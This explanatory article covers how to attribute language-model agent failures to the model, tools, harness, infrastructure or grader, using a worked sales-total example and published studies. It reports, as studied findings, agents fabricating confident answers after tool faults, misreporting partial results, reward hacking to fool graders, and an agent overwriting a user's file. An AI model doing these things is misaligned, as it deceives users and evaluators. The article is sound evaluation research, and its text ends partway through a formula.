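# Deciding whether a language-model agent's failure came from its tools or from its own reasoning

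## Who can be at fault when an agent fails

Failure attribution means deciding which component, and which step, caused an AI agent to fail a task. An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a database and reading their results. It may fail because the model made a bad decision, a tool returned bad data, the software connecting the model to its tools has a bug, or a machine went down. The test that judged the answer may also be wrong.

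Developers need to know whether a failure came from the agent's tools, its reasoning or the test, because the answer determines what they change. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of agent systems, that attempts at improvement lack direction without reliable diagnosis. The test can be at fault because its measurements may not be valid. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, sorted the failures documented in 27 earlier papers into six clusters. Five concern what agents do, from malformed tool calls to unsafe actions, and the sixth concerns the validity of the measurements.

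### How a run works

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file or query a database. The software around it, called the harness, supplies that ability by running a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final reply to the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

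The prompt grows with every pass because it includes the earlier messages, calls and results. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and an agent may make hundreds of calls for one request, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. The harness therefore controls what text the model receives at each step. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that a harness determines which tools the model may call, what form their results come back in, how the system recovers from failures and when the run must stop.

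"Harness" has two meanings, which causes some confusion. In writing about agents, the word alone usually means the software around the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. An evaluation harness is the infrastructure that hands out test tasks, records the runs and grades them. The paper treats the boundary between the two kinds of harness as a question in its own right.

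The environment is everything outside the model and the harness that the agent acts on: tools, files, services and the machine they run on. The last part is the grader, which is the test, script or second model that decides whether the agent did the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome, which the grader should check. For example, if an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

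The full record of a run is its trajectory, which some engineers call a "trace" or "transcript". In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) say that each step contains the model's reasoning, its proposed action, the action actually taken, and the observation that came back. They also say that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. Runs on software issues often exceed 40 steps, and a wrong decision at step 7 may not show until step 50.

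Qi and colleagues write the loop in symbols, and the notation is handy for locating faults. At step t the agent has an observation xₜ and a memory mₜ. It selects an action uₜ, and a tool returns a result oₜ. The memory then becomes

mₜ₊₁ = ψ(mₜ, hₜ), where hₜ = (xₜ, uₜ, oₜ).

If the model chooses a poor uₜ from sound inputs, the error is the model's. If uₜ is sensible but oₜ is wrong, that points to the tool or the environment. If both are fine but part of oₜ is missing from mₜ₊₁, the fault lies in the update ψ, which in most working agents is harness code. These equations don't include the grader, so even a careful check of the loop won't reveal an error in the test.

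### One wrong total, five causes

Suppose a chain of 40 stores keeps a table with one row per store per month, and each row lists gross sales and net sales (gross less refunds). Someone asks an agent for total net sales in the first quarter. The correct answer is $4.82 million, made up of $1.51 million in January, $1.49 million in February and $1.82 million in March. A grader compares the agent's number with a stored reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 0, and any of the following could be the reason.

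| What went wrong | Total reported | Score | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database crashed before the March query | $3.00 million | 0 | Restore the database and retry |
| The query tool returned 100 of 120 rows | $3.92 million | 0 | Repair the tool |
| The harness dropped the middle 40 rows | $3.33 million | 0 | Fix the harness |
| The model summed the gross column | $5.30 million | 0 | Train the model |
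| The reference answer was wrong | $4.82 million | 0 | Fix the benchmark |

In the crash, the agent requested the sales data one month at a time. It received January and February, but the March query returned a connection error, so it reported a two-month sum of $3.00 million and noted that March was unavailable. The grader read only the number. A crash like this is a loud fault, meaning a tool or environment fault with a visible sign such as an error message or a timeout. It is also an infrastructure failure, a run broken by the machines or services hosting it. The run contains almost no evidence about how well the model handles sales data, and the sensible response is to run the task again. The agent's honesty in this version is realistic, since *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents honestly disclose a tool's failure when they are told of it. If the agent had presented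 the $3.00 million as the total for the whole quarter, the model would share the blame, and its share would depend on rules that somebody has to write down.

The short query result is harder to spot. The tool stopped at 100 rows and left out $0.90 million of March sales without indicating it. This is a silent fault, meaning a tool or environment fault that returns a plausible but wrong or incomplete result with no error. A retry would fetch the same 100 rows, so somebody has to change the tool to return everything or at least report how many rows it left out.

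Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, give a nearly identical example, in which an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent reports them as "the records". They searched 15 scientific tools for such cases and confirmed 91 by hand, placing 52 in the tools' programming interfaces and 25 in the wrappers, the thin layers of code that present those interfaces to an agent. The search started from mismatches in the tools' documentation, which would tend to turn up interface gaps, so the split is weak evidence about how often agents misread good data.

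Agents recognize explicit tool errors more often than plausible wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, broke tools on purpose and found that agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, against 58.8% when the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% probably overstates how often they detected the wrong value. Missing a fault can lead an agent to make up an answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), which covers real faults such as truncated query results and locked databases, between 6% and 26% of faulted runs ended with a confident, made-up answer.

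Now suppose the tool returned all 120 rows, sorted by month, and the harness kept only the first 40 and the last 40 to save space, which removed February. The tool worked correctly, so this is not a silent fault in the sense just given, but the model still received a table that looked complete and was missing data. An investigator can tell whether the tool or the harness dropped the rows only if the log includes both the tool's raw output and what reached the model.

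Harness faults of this kind also occur in commercial products. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug made the clearing recur on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users complained of forgetfulness and odd tool choices, which could suggest a weaker model. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it by changing the harness.

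Only the failure in the fourth row of the table is the model's own mistake. Every component worked and all 120 rows arrived, but the model added up the wrong column. More training, a stronger model or clearer column names might help. Good agents often make this kind of mistake. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office data tasks, breaks down the 101 tasks out of 420 that its best-scoring system failed. The system typically picked the wrong one of two similarly named records or searched with a slightly wrong filter. Formatting accounted for just 4% of the causes on the answer side.

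In the last row, the agent did everything right. The person who wrote the reference answer had summed gross sales, so the grader compared the agent's correct total with an incorrect one. A model that also summed gross sales would have passed. This is a task defect, which is an error in the task, its starting files, its reference answer or its grader. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found a similar defect in a widely used set of database questions. One question was about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query also counted kindergarten. They judged 52.8% of the examples in the set to contain some kind of error.

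### Why a pass or a fail is not enough

All five runs score 0, but each remedy in the table suits only one of them. Retrying every failed run will fix the crash but not the truncating tool. Training on every failure will do harm in the last case, because it would push the model away from net sales and towards gross. Kraishan observes that even among tool faults, a trial counts as failed whether the agent never noticed the problem or noticed it and could not work around it, and that the two need different fixes.

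Rising scores need the same scrutiny. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's account of a talk by the Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra, describes a newer model that beat its predecessor by nine points on a test for data-analysis agents. Buleandra read the transcripts and found that the newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a query returns, and that this habit happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the gain disappeared after the harness was fixed. Anthropic's guide reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader, among other problems, rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes to the tasks and grading and a move to a less restrictive harness. Because the test and the harness both changed, we can't tell from the two scores how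 much each contributed to the 53-point gain, but it is hard to credit any of it to the model.

An agent can also pass a test despite making a mistake. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on business questions at a large online marketplace, including a comparison of first-quarter revenue between years. In one run the headline figures came within about 0.3% of the expert's answer, but the agent had taken them from a table other than the prescribed one and skipped the breakdown needed to explain why revenue had changed. Across 30 finance runs with the stronger of two model configurations, it used a non-standard source table in 15 and left out the expected breakdown in 27. All 30 answers looked complete and plausible, so a grader that checked only for those qualities would have passed them.

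Both the agent and the benchmark can be at fault in the same failed task. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) audited 81 failed tasks in which an agent had to load and reshape data. Only the agent had erred in 14 of them, only the benchmark in 12, and both in the other 55. Fault was easier to assign for individual columns. They examined 660 mismatched columns one at a time and attributed 442 to the agent and 218 to the benchmark. Three independent annotators, given a sample of 50 columns and the analysis reports, reached the same verdict on agent versus benchmark about 95% of the time. So people can agree on fault when the unit is small and somebody has already worked out the correct query, but most failed runs don't meet those conditions.

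### The order of work

The order of an investigation matters because each stage rules out cases that would mislead the next. A team that starts with the trajectory can spend an afternoon looking for the model's mistake in a run that has none.

The team sets the rules for assigning fault before any run. For the quarterly total, it would decide in advance who is at fault when a two-month sum is presented as a whole quarter after a crash. It then sets aside invalid runs, such as the one that lost its database. Kolli and colleagues check for invalid runs before scoring, and they count hard errors, authentication failures and early refusals to answer. One of their two model configurations gave up early on 73% of its runs and failed the check. A refusal may well be the model's own choice, so it can be hard to tell an invalid run from a weak agent.

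Next the team checks the task, here by adding up the net column by hand and comparing the result with the reference answer. Reading the trajectory is worthwhile only after this check. The team reads it, or has a language model read it, to find the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. To test the suspected step, the team restores the run to the moment before it, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. If the agent reports $4.82 million once it has all 120 rows, and does so on several attempts (a model's output varies from run to run), the missing rows were very probably the cause.

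Finding out what caused a failure may lead to a bug report or a corrected reference answer. It may also determine whether the run is used for training or for measuring calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Training on a false zero, a failing reward for a fault that wasn't the model's, teaches the model the wrong lesson.

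## Choosing the rules for assigning fault

Researchers use at least three definitions of the step at which a run went wrong. Two careful annotators who follow different definitions can blame different steps in the same record, so the choice of definition partly determines how often annotators blame the model.

The quarterly sales question shows where the definitions part. Take the version in which the query tool cut the result short, and suppose the run went like this:

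1. The agent reads the table's description, which lists 40 stores with one row per store per month.
2. It requests the rows for the quarter. The tool returns 100 of the 120 rows and gives no warning.
3. It counts the rows for each month and gets 40, 40 and 20.
4. It adds up the net column anyway.
5. It reports $3.92 million.

### Three definitions of the faulty step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, put the decisive step (the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run) into symbols for systems in which several agents take turns on one task. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave everything before it alone, and call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. For a failed run, the decisive step is

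t* = min { t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

In the sales run this is step 2. If the agent had asked the database to compute the sum, the reply would have been a single row, the tool's 100-row limit would not have mattered, and the total would have been $4.82 million. But the query the agent wrote was not wrong, and Zhang and colleagues refer to correcting a mistake, which might exclude step 2. *ReCast* (2026), a method for locating faulty steps, also tests whether changing a step would change the outcome, but considers only the model's actions. It therefore never labels a bad tool result as the faulty step, and instead assigns the blame to whichever of the agent's actions could have avoided it.

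Which step is at fault also depends on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues correct the later actions too, so an early step can be blamed even if the agent would otherwise have made another mistake. In *ReCast*, the system continues on its own from the correction. This is closer to a real experiment, but the same correction may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first unrecoverable failure, meaning the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent never recovers. Their example is a run from Who&When, a dataset by Zhang and colleagues. A web-browsing agent could not get some documents, and Who&When places the failure there, at step 3. Barke and colleagues point out that the coordinating agent got around this by handing the job to a file agent. At step 33 the file agent tried to open a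 PDF at a path that did not exist, and the run never recovered, so they label step 33. Both labels may be right by their own rules, since the later error might never have come up if the browsing agent had fetched the documents.

In the sales run, rows went missing at step 2, but the agent could have recovered using the counts from step 3. It failed to do so at step 4, so step 4 is the natural label. An annotator who treats the short result as a failure in itself could still defend step 2.

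Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, count a step as an error only if it meets three conditions. It must be a decision that changes the state of the task, not one that only reads something. It must be wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point. And it must send the task away from any path that could still solve it. This last condition can't be quite literal, because they also allow a later step to offset an error. Annotators judge the agent's thoughts and actions but never the observation, which is whatever the environment sent back.

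Under this rule, step 2 is not an error, but step 4 is, because the agent knew there were 40 stores and had just counted 20 rows for March. If the agent had not counted the rows at step 3, the decisive step would still be step 2, but annotators using the evidence rule would have to decide whether the agent should have noticed on its own that it had 100 rows instead of 120. They might well find no error in a run that failed.

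The choice of definition depends on the purpose of the label. The decisive step suits a team that wants the whole system to work, because it marks a place where a change would have helped, and the team can test this by re-running the agent. It is a poor measure of the model's quality, since the decisive step can be a sensible action. The evidence rule is fairer to the model but leaves some tool faults unlabeled.

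Some benchmarks mix the definitions. The judge's prompt in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes an error without which the run could have succeeded, but favours the first step where the agent had enough information to proceed correctly and still went wrong. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) has rules for common ties. If one agent hands another a flawed instruction and the second carries it out, the handoff is the faulty step. An error that the agents repair before the end does not count. If a later check misses an earlier error, the earlier step is still the faulty one, which in the sales run would favour step 2 over step 4.

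### What the AgentRx categories cover

Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed runs by hand: 39 from τ-bench (simulated retail customer service), 42 from Flash (agents that diagnose incidents in cloud services), 44 from Magentic-One (a team of agents for web and file tasks) and 45 from two earlier collections. The first release, described in Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, had 115 runs, and some papers still cite that number. Annotators marked every failure in a run and then chose the critical one, which matters because the 44 Magentic-One runs alone contained 295 marked failures. Reading took an average of 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours in all.

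Each critical failure falls into one of nine categories. The last four columns give the percentage of failed runs in each category. Barke and colleagues do not sort the categories by blame, so the third column is an inference from their definitions.

| Category | What happened | Fault lies with | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Earlier collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence | The agent skipped, changed or added steps | Agent | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
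| Invention of information | The agent relied on something no source supported | Agent | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| Invalid invocation | The agent made a malformed tool call | Agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent reasoned wrongly from a result | Agent | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent pursued the wrong goal | Agent | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
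| Under-specified intent | Necessary information was missing | User, often also agent | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent not supported | No available tool could do the job | Toolset or task | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or a website blocked the agent | Environment | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 |
| System failure | A tool or service was unreachable | Infrastructure | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

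Under-specified intent is an awkward category because the user and the agent share the blame. The annotators' checklist for it includes whether the agent failed to ask for the missing information, and a third of the τ-bench failures fall into this category.

The system failure category covers only faults with an explicit sign, such as a timeout or a refused connection, so its low count (8 of the 170 runs) doesn't show that environments seldom cause failures. It would exclude the tool that silently returned 100 rows and a harness that dropped February. No category covers a wrong reference answer. The checklist has a tenth option, "inconclusive", but annotators should use it sparingly. Many would probably file the sales run under misinterpretation of tool output, which includes considering only part of a result, and so blame the agent.

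Categories also change as other researchers borrow them. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) describes its nine categories as AgentRx's with minor changes of wording, but it adds looping and trust in malicious content and omits system failures and guardrails. All nine therefore describe something the agent did, and the share of failures in each category isn't comparable across the two papers.

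### How far annotators agree

Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs and reached a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. With the Magentic-One shares in the table, pₑ is about 0.21. Two annotators who agreed on 90% of those runs would have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.87. The three pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90.

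The correction for chance agreement matters most for rare labels. If two people each label 5% of runs as system failures at random, they will agree on about 90% of runs, but their kappa will be about zero.

A kappa of 0.89 is high, but it is weak evidence that annotators can tell tool faults from agent faults. The 30 runs came from τ-bench, Flash and Magentic-One, where 8 of 125 runs were system failures, so the sample would include about two. The annotators had also developed the categories on those three sets and used their disagreements to refine the definitions.

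Agreement on which step went wrong tends to be lower. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 for the earliest decisive step in coding runs. Rahman and colleagues report 0.77 for whether a run contains a mistake and 0.73 for which step contains it.

People can also agree on a label that the rules forced on them. The Who&When annotators set aside the labels they had any doubt about, 15% to 30% depending on the annotator, then discussed them until they reached consensus. Their written guideline required them to name one agent even when no agent had made an obvious mistake, so they would still have to blame an agent for a run ruined by a broken website.

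### Failed runs with no faulty step

The rule of Rahman and colleagues allows for a failed run in which no step was wrong. They studied 2,518 runs on software repairs, terminal tasks and bioinformatics. In 588 of them, about 43% of all the failures, annotators could not find a single first mistake. Rahman and colleagues interpret these as failures that build up gradually over several weak decisions. That is plausible for many, but annotators never judge what the environment sends back, so a run spoiled by a silent tool fault or a wrong test would land in the same group. The 43% therefore includes an unknown number of failures that the agent did not cause.

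Their list of 88 error types adds to the confusion because two of them cover external faults (a tool that misbehaves and an environment that changes). People marked the mistakes and a model then sorted them into these types, so an agent's step could be marked as a mistake and then labeled a tool error.

The agent failed the task in 69.5% of runs where annotators found a first mistake. In 38.5% of these runs, it never acknowledged the mistake, according to the model used to review them. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Terminal agents usually noticed theirs but solved the task only 19% of the time. Within each of these two domains, noticing the mistake changed the recovery rate by no more than two percentage points.

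Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between domains to the environment, because software projects come with tests that catch an error and confirm a fix. If so, which failure counts as the first unrecoverable one depends partly on the environment. The same mistake would be minor in a well-tested code base but the critical failure in a bare terminal, so a team that uses that definition to compare models needs to hold the environment fixed.

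The study also supports labeling an early step rather than simply the most common kind of error. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45.1% of all mistakes, but only 35% of them were new errors, and the rest followed from something earlier. Reasoning errors made up 10.8% of mistakes, and 69% of them were new. In software runs, the chance of a wrong step was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one.

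### Faults that need both the model and the harness

Some failures can't be attributed to a single component under any of these definitions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, looked for such failures in the public issue trackers of two coding agents, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They filtered 32,373 issues down to 3,037 bug reports that involved a call to the model and had drawn enough discussion to analyse. In 255 of these, or 8.4%, the failure appeared only when the model gave a particular kind of reply and the harness handled it badly. Because the sample contains only much-discussed bug reports, this percentage doesn't measure how often such faults occur in ordinary use.

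In one Gemini CLI report, the model wrote a commit message (the note that accompanies a code change) and put some of the words between backticks. The message was valid text, but the harness passed it to the shell, which runs anything between backticks as a command, and those words disappeared from the message. The run would have worked if either the model had avoided backticks or the harness had protected them, so the decisive-step test doesn't show which was at fault. A rule that considers only the model's actions would blame the model regardless of the evidence.

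The symptom is also a poor guide to fault. When the model supplied an unexpected tool argument, 11 of the 12 LangChain cases ended in a crash, because LangChain often lets the underlying error propagate. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model for another try, and 13 of its 29 cases became loops of repeated attempts. Sorting by symptom would therefore put similar model replies into separate categories.

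Users and developers often disagreed about where to make the repair. Users proposed a change to the harness or complained about the harness in 168 of the 255 reports. Developers merged a harness fix in 62, attributed the problem to the model in 39, and took part without deciding where the fix belonged in 116. In one Codex case, the agent had overwritten a user's changes to a file. The user wanted the harness to check file versions before applying an edit, but an OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem had to be solved at the model level. These counts show where people wanted a repair, which is weaker evidence about cause. Users can patch an open-source harness but cannot retrain the model, so it is not surprising that they preferred harness fixes.

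*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about systems with several agents. If a defect entered through shared state or an outdated permission, blaming the last agent to touch it leads people to repair a component that behaved correctly given its inputs.

### A label with room for shared and unknown causes

A workable label records separately where the fault started, whether the agent could have noticed it, and whether the agent recovered. Any of these can be undetermined. The examples below include the case left open earlier, in which an agent, after a crash, presents a two-month sum as the total for the whole quarter.

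| Run | Origin | Could the agent have noticed? | Did it recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database crashes and the agent presents $3.00 million as the full quarter | Infrastructure | Yes | No |
| The tool returns 100 of 120 rows and the agent ignores its own count | Tool | Yes | No |
| The tool returns 100 of 120 rows and the agent never counts them | Tool | Undetermined | No |
| The shell removes the words between backticks | Model and harness | Undetermined | No |
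| The browsing agent cannot get the documents and a file agent takes over | Undetermined | Yes | Yes |

In the crash, the infrastructure broke the run and the agent then misreported it. The label records both facts, so a team can exclude the run when estimating how well the model handles sales data and still count the misreport against the model.

The origin is the earliest point at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the origin from the decisive step and expects it to fall at or before that step; an origin after the decisive step is a real disagreement that somebody should investigate. The originating event was a decision in only 40 of the paper's 95 failed runs. The list of possible origins should stay short, perhaps the model, tool, harness, infrastructure, task or grader, and user. When two language models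 sorted the mistakes in the study by Rahman and colleagues, their agreement (kappa) was 0.66 for ten broad families but only 0.30 for the fine types.

A label for joint origin needs a strict condition, or annotators will use it whenever a case is difficult. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) uses one primary label and reserves "mixed" for runs in which the agent and outside conditions both contributed, or in which the evidence supports no dominant source. Those two cases would be better as separate labels, since knowing that a failure had two causes is different from not knowing its cause. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) allows a primary cause alongside contributing ones, which would suit the crash.

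To decide whether the agent could have noticed the fault, an annotator should apply the evidence rule and point to the line in the record that revealed the fault, such as the count of 40, 40 and 20. A person should also sign the final label. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* separates the automated proposal from the signed attribution and lets the tentative label stand for minor, transient failures.

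The rules have to allow "undetermined" as a final answer. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* lets a run stay contested, without counting it as the agent's success or failure, if two source systems disagree about whether a shipment took place. Similarly, if the log of the sales run holds only the rows that reached the model, the origin of the failure stays undetermined until somebody runs the query outside the harness and counts the rows.

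## Setting aside crashed and incomplete runs

Once a team has its rules, its first job is to find the runs in which the agent never had a fair chance. This rarely requires reading the agent's reasoning, because the evidence is usually in the log. Many agents work inside a container, a sealed-off workspace on a shared machine, and the log records how the container stopped.

| Sign in the log | Likely cause | How the agent could still be responsible |
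|---|---|---|
| The agent took no step | The harness or environment failed at startup | Almost never |
| The call to the model failed after every retry | The service hosting the model was down | The model's reply exceeded its length limit |
| The system killed the container | It ran out of memory, or the host failed | The agent's own command used up the memory |
| The run hit its time limit | A service or tool was slow | The agent went in circles |
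| There is no submission the grader can read | The handoff failed | The agent stopped early or saved its file in the wrong place |
| There is no grader result | The grader crashed | The submitted program hung when the grader ran it |

Only the first sign is close to conclusive. This screen also won't catch a wrong reference answer.

### What SWE-Marathon left out

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 746 failed runs on ten of the 20 large programming projects in their benchmark, *SWE-Marathon*. They set aside 141 runs in which the harness or environment crashed before the agent took a step, and another 79 whose records did not support a confident verdict. They attributed the remaining 526 failures to the agent. GPT-5.5 read and labeled each run, and a fixed rule turned its labels into five categories, including reward hacking, in which the agent tries to fool the grader instead of doing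 the task. The last column below gives the shares with all 220 excluded runs put back.

| Category | Runs | Share of 526 (%) | Share of 746 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation failure | 219 | 41.6 | 29.4 |
| Timeout | 165 | 31.4 | 22.1 |
| Reward hacking | 81 | 15.4 | 10.9 |
| Premature termination | 40 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Poor self-verification | 21 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Infrastructure crash | 141 | – | 18.9 |
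| Too little evidence | 79 | – | 10.6 |

Counting the excluded runs reduces the shares of the five agent categories proportionally, so their order relative to each other stays the same. But infrastructure crashes become the third most common outcome, ahead of reward hacking, and the agent's share of all failures falls to 70.5%.

Excluding the 79 unclear runs is harder to justify than excluding the 141 crashes, since some of the unclear runs were probably the agent's fault. If all of them were, the agent's share would be 81.1%. If all 79 were timeouts, timeouts would outnumber implementation failures 244 to 219 and become the largest category.

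The test for a crash is also narrow. The sales agent that lost its database before the March query had already taken several steps, so its run would not count as an infrastructure crash. The 141 crashes don't give a crash rate for the benchmark either, because the 746 failures must include runs from outside the main experiment. That experiment had only 650 runs on these ten projects, from 13 configurations with five attempts per project.

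### When the agent's own command ends the run

Desai and colleagues attribute timeouts to the agent, and some agents clearly wasted their time, including one that made 877 identical tool calls in a row. But the agents did not know their time limits, which ranged from 2 to 10 hours, so they could not plan around them. The harness may have contributed too. Of the 83 timeouts that Desai and colleagues audited, 63 came from Terminus 2, an open-source harness used in seven of the 13 configurations. About 32% of tool calls in Terminus 2 repeated an earlier call, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Attributing a timeout to the agent in this study therefore means attributing it to the model and harness together.

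Memory kills raise the same problem. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of the computing resources that agents use, found that 98.5% of sudden rises in memory use happened during tool calls, and that memory use could change by 2.9 GB within a second. If so, the agent's own commands will have triggered nearly every memory kill, so checking who ran the command won't separate the fair kills from the unfair ones.

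It is more useful to ask whether a sound solution fits within the limit. In revising version 2.0 of its benchmark of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench (2026) found that eight of the 89 tasks had budgets too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. If a run is killed on one of those tasks, the task may be at fault. But if the container dies because the sales agent loaded five years of raw transactions into memory, when the database could have returned the total in a single row, the agent is at fault.

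The size of the limit also changes what a benchmark measures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting killed a container as soon as it exceeded the task's listed resources, and the loosest had no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks at the strictest setting to 2.1% at three times the listed resources and 0.5% with no cap. Up to three times the listed resources, the success rate changed only within noise (p = 0.40), because most of the agents whose containers crashed had not been on course to succeed.

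Above three times the listed resources, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources did more than prevent crashes. They also let agents use methods that need more resources. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works under a generous limit, but under a tight one it exhausts the memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within either limit. Success rose by 6 points in total from the strictest limit to no limit (p < 0.01). Terminal-Bench's listed resources cover both processor and memory, so this experiment doesn't separate their effects. A second experiment changed only memory, on 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects, and scores were 1.54 points higher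 with five times the memory.

Ordinary variation between runs can hide effects of this size. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a version of SWE-bench and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings are documented and match.

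Anthropic recommends two limits for each task: a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher threshold at which the system kills the container. The gap should be large enough to absorb brief spikes but small enough that scores at the two limits differ only by noise. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) is stricter and scores memory kills and timeouts as the agent's failures. This is easier to defend for *Accelerate Bench* than for other benchmarks because its tasks involve making scientific programs run faster, and careful use of a machine is part of that skill.

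### Finishing a run and getting it right

Screening gives a verdict on single runs, and counting the verdicts shows how reliably a system finishes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, a study from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, did this for 52,168 trajectories across six benchmarks. For attempt r at task i, let N be 1 if the run ended normally and V be 1 if it left something the grader could process. The run is a valid completion if both are 1, so U = N × V. With a set of tasks T and R attempts at each, the Valid Completion Rate is

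VCR = (1 / (|T| × R)) Σᵢ Σᵣ Uᵢ,ᵣ.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of 25 tasks, for 100 runs. If 80 runs end normally but five of those leave no usable answer, the rate of valid answers is 75%, regardless of how many are correct. Benchmarks define a valid answer differently. On SWE-bench tasks, the grader must be able to apply the agent's code change. On AgentSkillOS, where agents produce files, a new file must appear at an expected location.

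The formula leaves out correctness because a run can finish cleanly without solving the task, or solve it and still crash. On the 45 SWE-bench tasks in the study, 25 runs fixed the bug but ended abnormally. DeepSeek V4 Pro, running in DeepSeek's own harness, finished all 180 of its attempts cleanly but left 53 unsolved. The rate is also a weak indicator of whether the environment worked. The sales agent that reported $3.00 million after the database crash would count as a valid completion, because it stopped normally and gave a number.

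The study also ran four models in each of four general-purpose harnesses, which helps to show whether the model or the harness is responsible for incomplete runs. The table gives the Valid Completion Rate, in percent, on the SWE-bench tasks.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.4 | 99.4 | 94.4 | 99.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 47.8 | 95.0 | 87.2 | 70.6 |
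| Kimi K2.7 | 25.6 | 95.0 | 96.1 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.6 | 80.6 | 88.9 | 92.2 | 98.3 |

The problem is the combination of Kimi and Codex CLI, rather than either one alone. Three in five of Kimi's runs in Codex CLI failed to finish, but Kimi finished 95% of its runs in OpenCode, and Qwen finished 98.3% of its runs in Codex CLI. A team that tried Kimi only in Codex CLI might wrongly blame the model.

Zhang and colleagues measure this with an interaction residual, the gap between a pair's actual rate and the rate its two components would predict on average:

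Δ = v(model, harness) − v(model) − v(harness) + v(overall).

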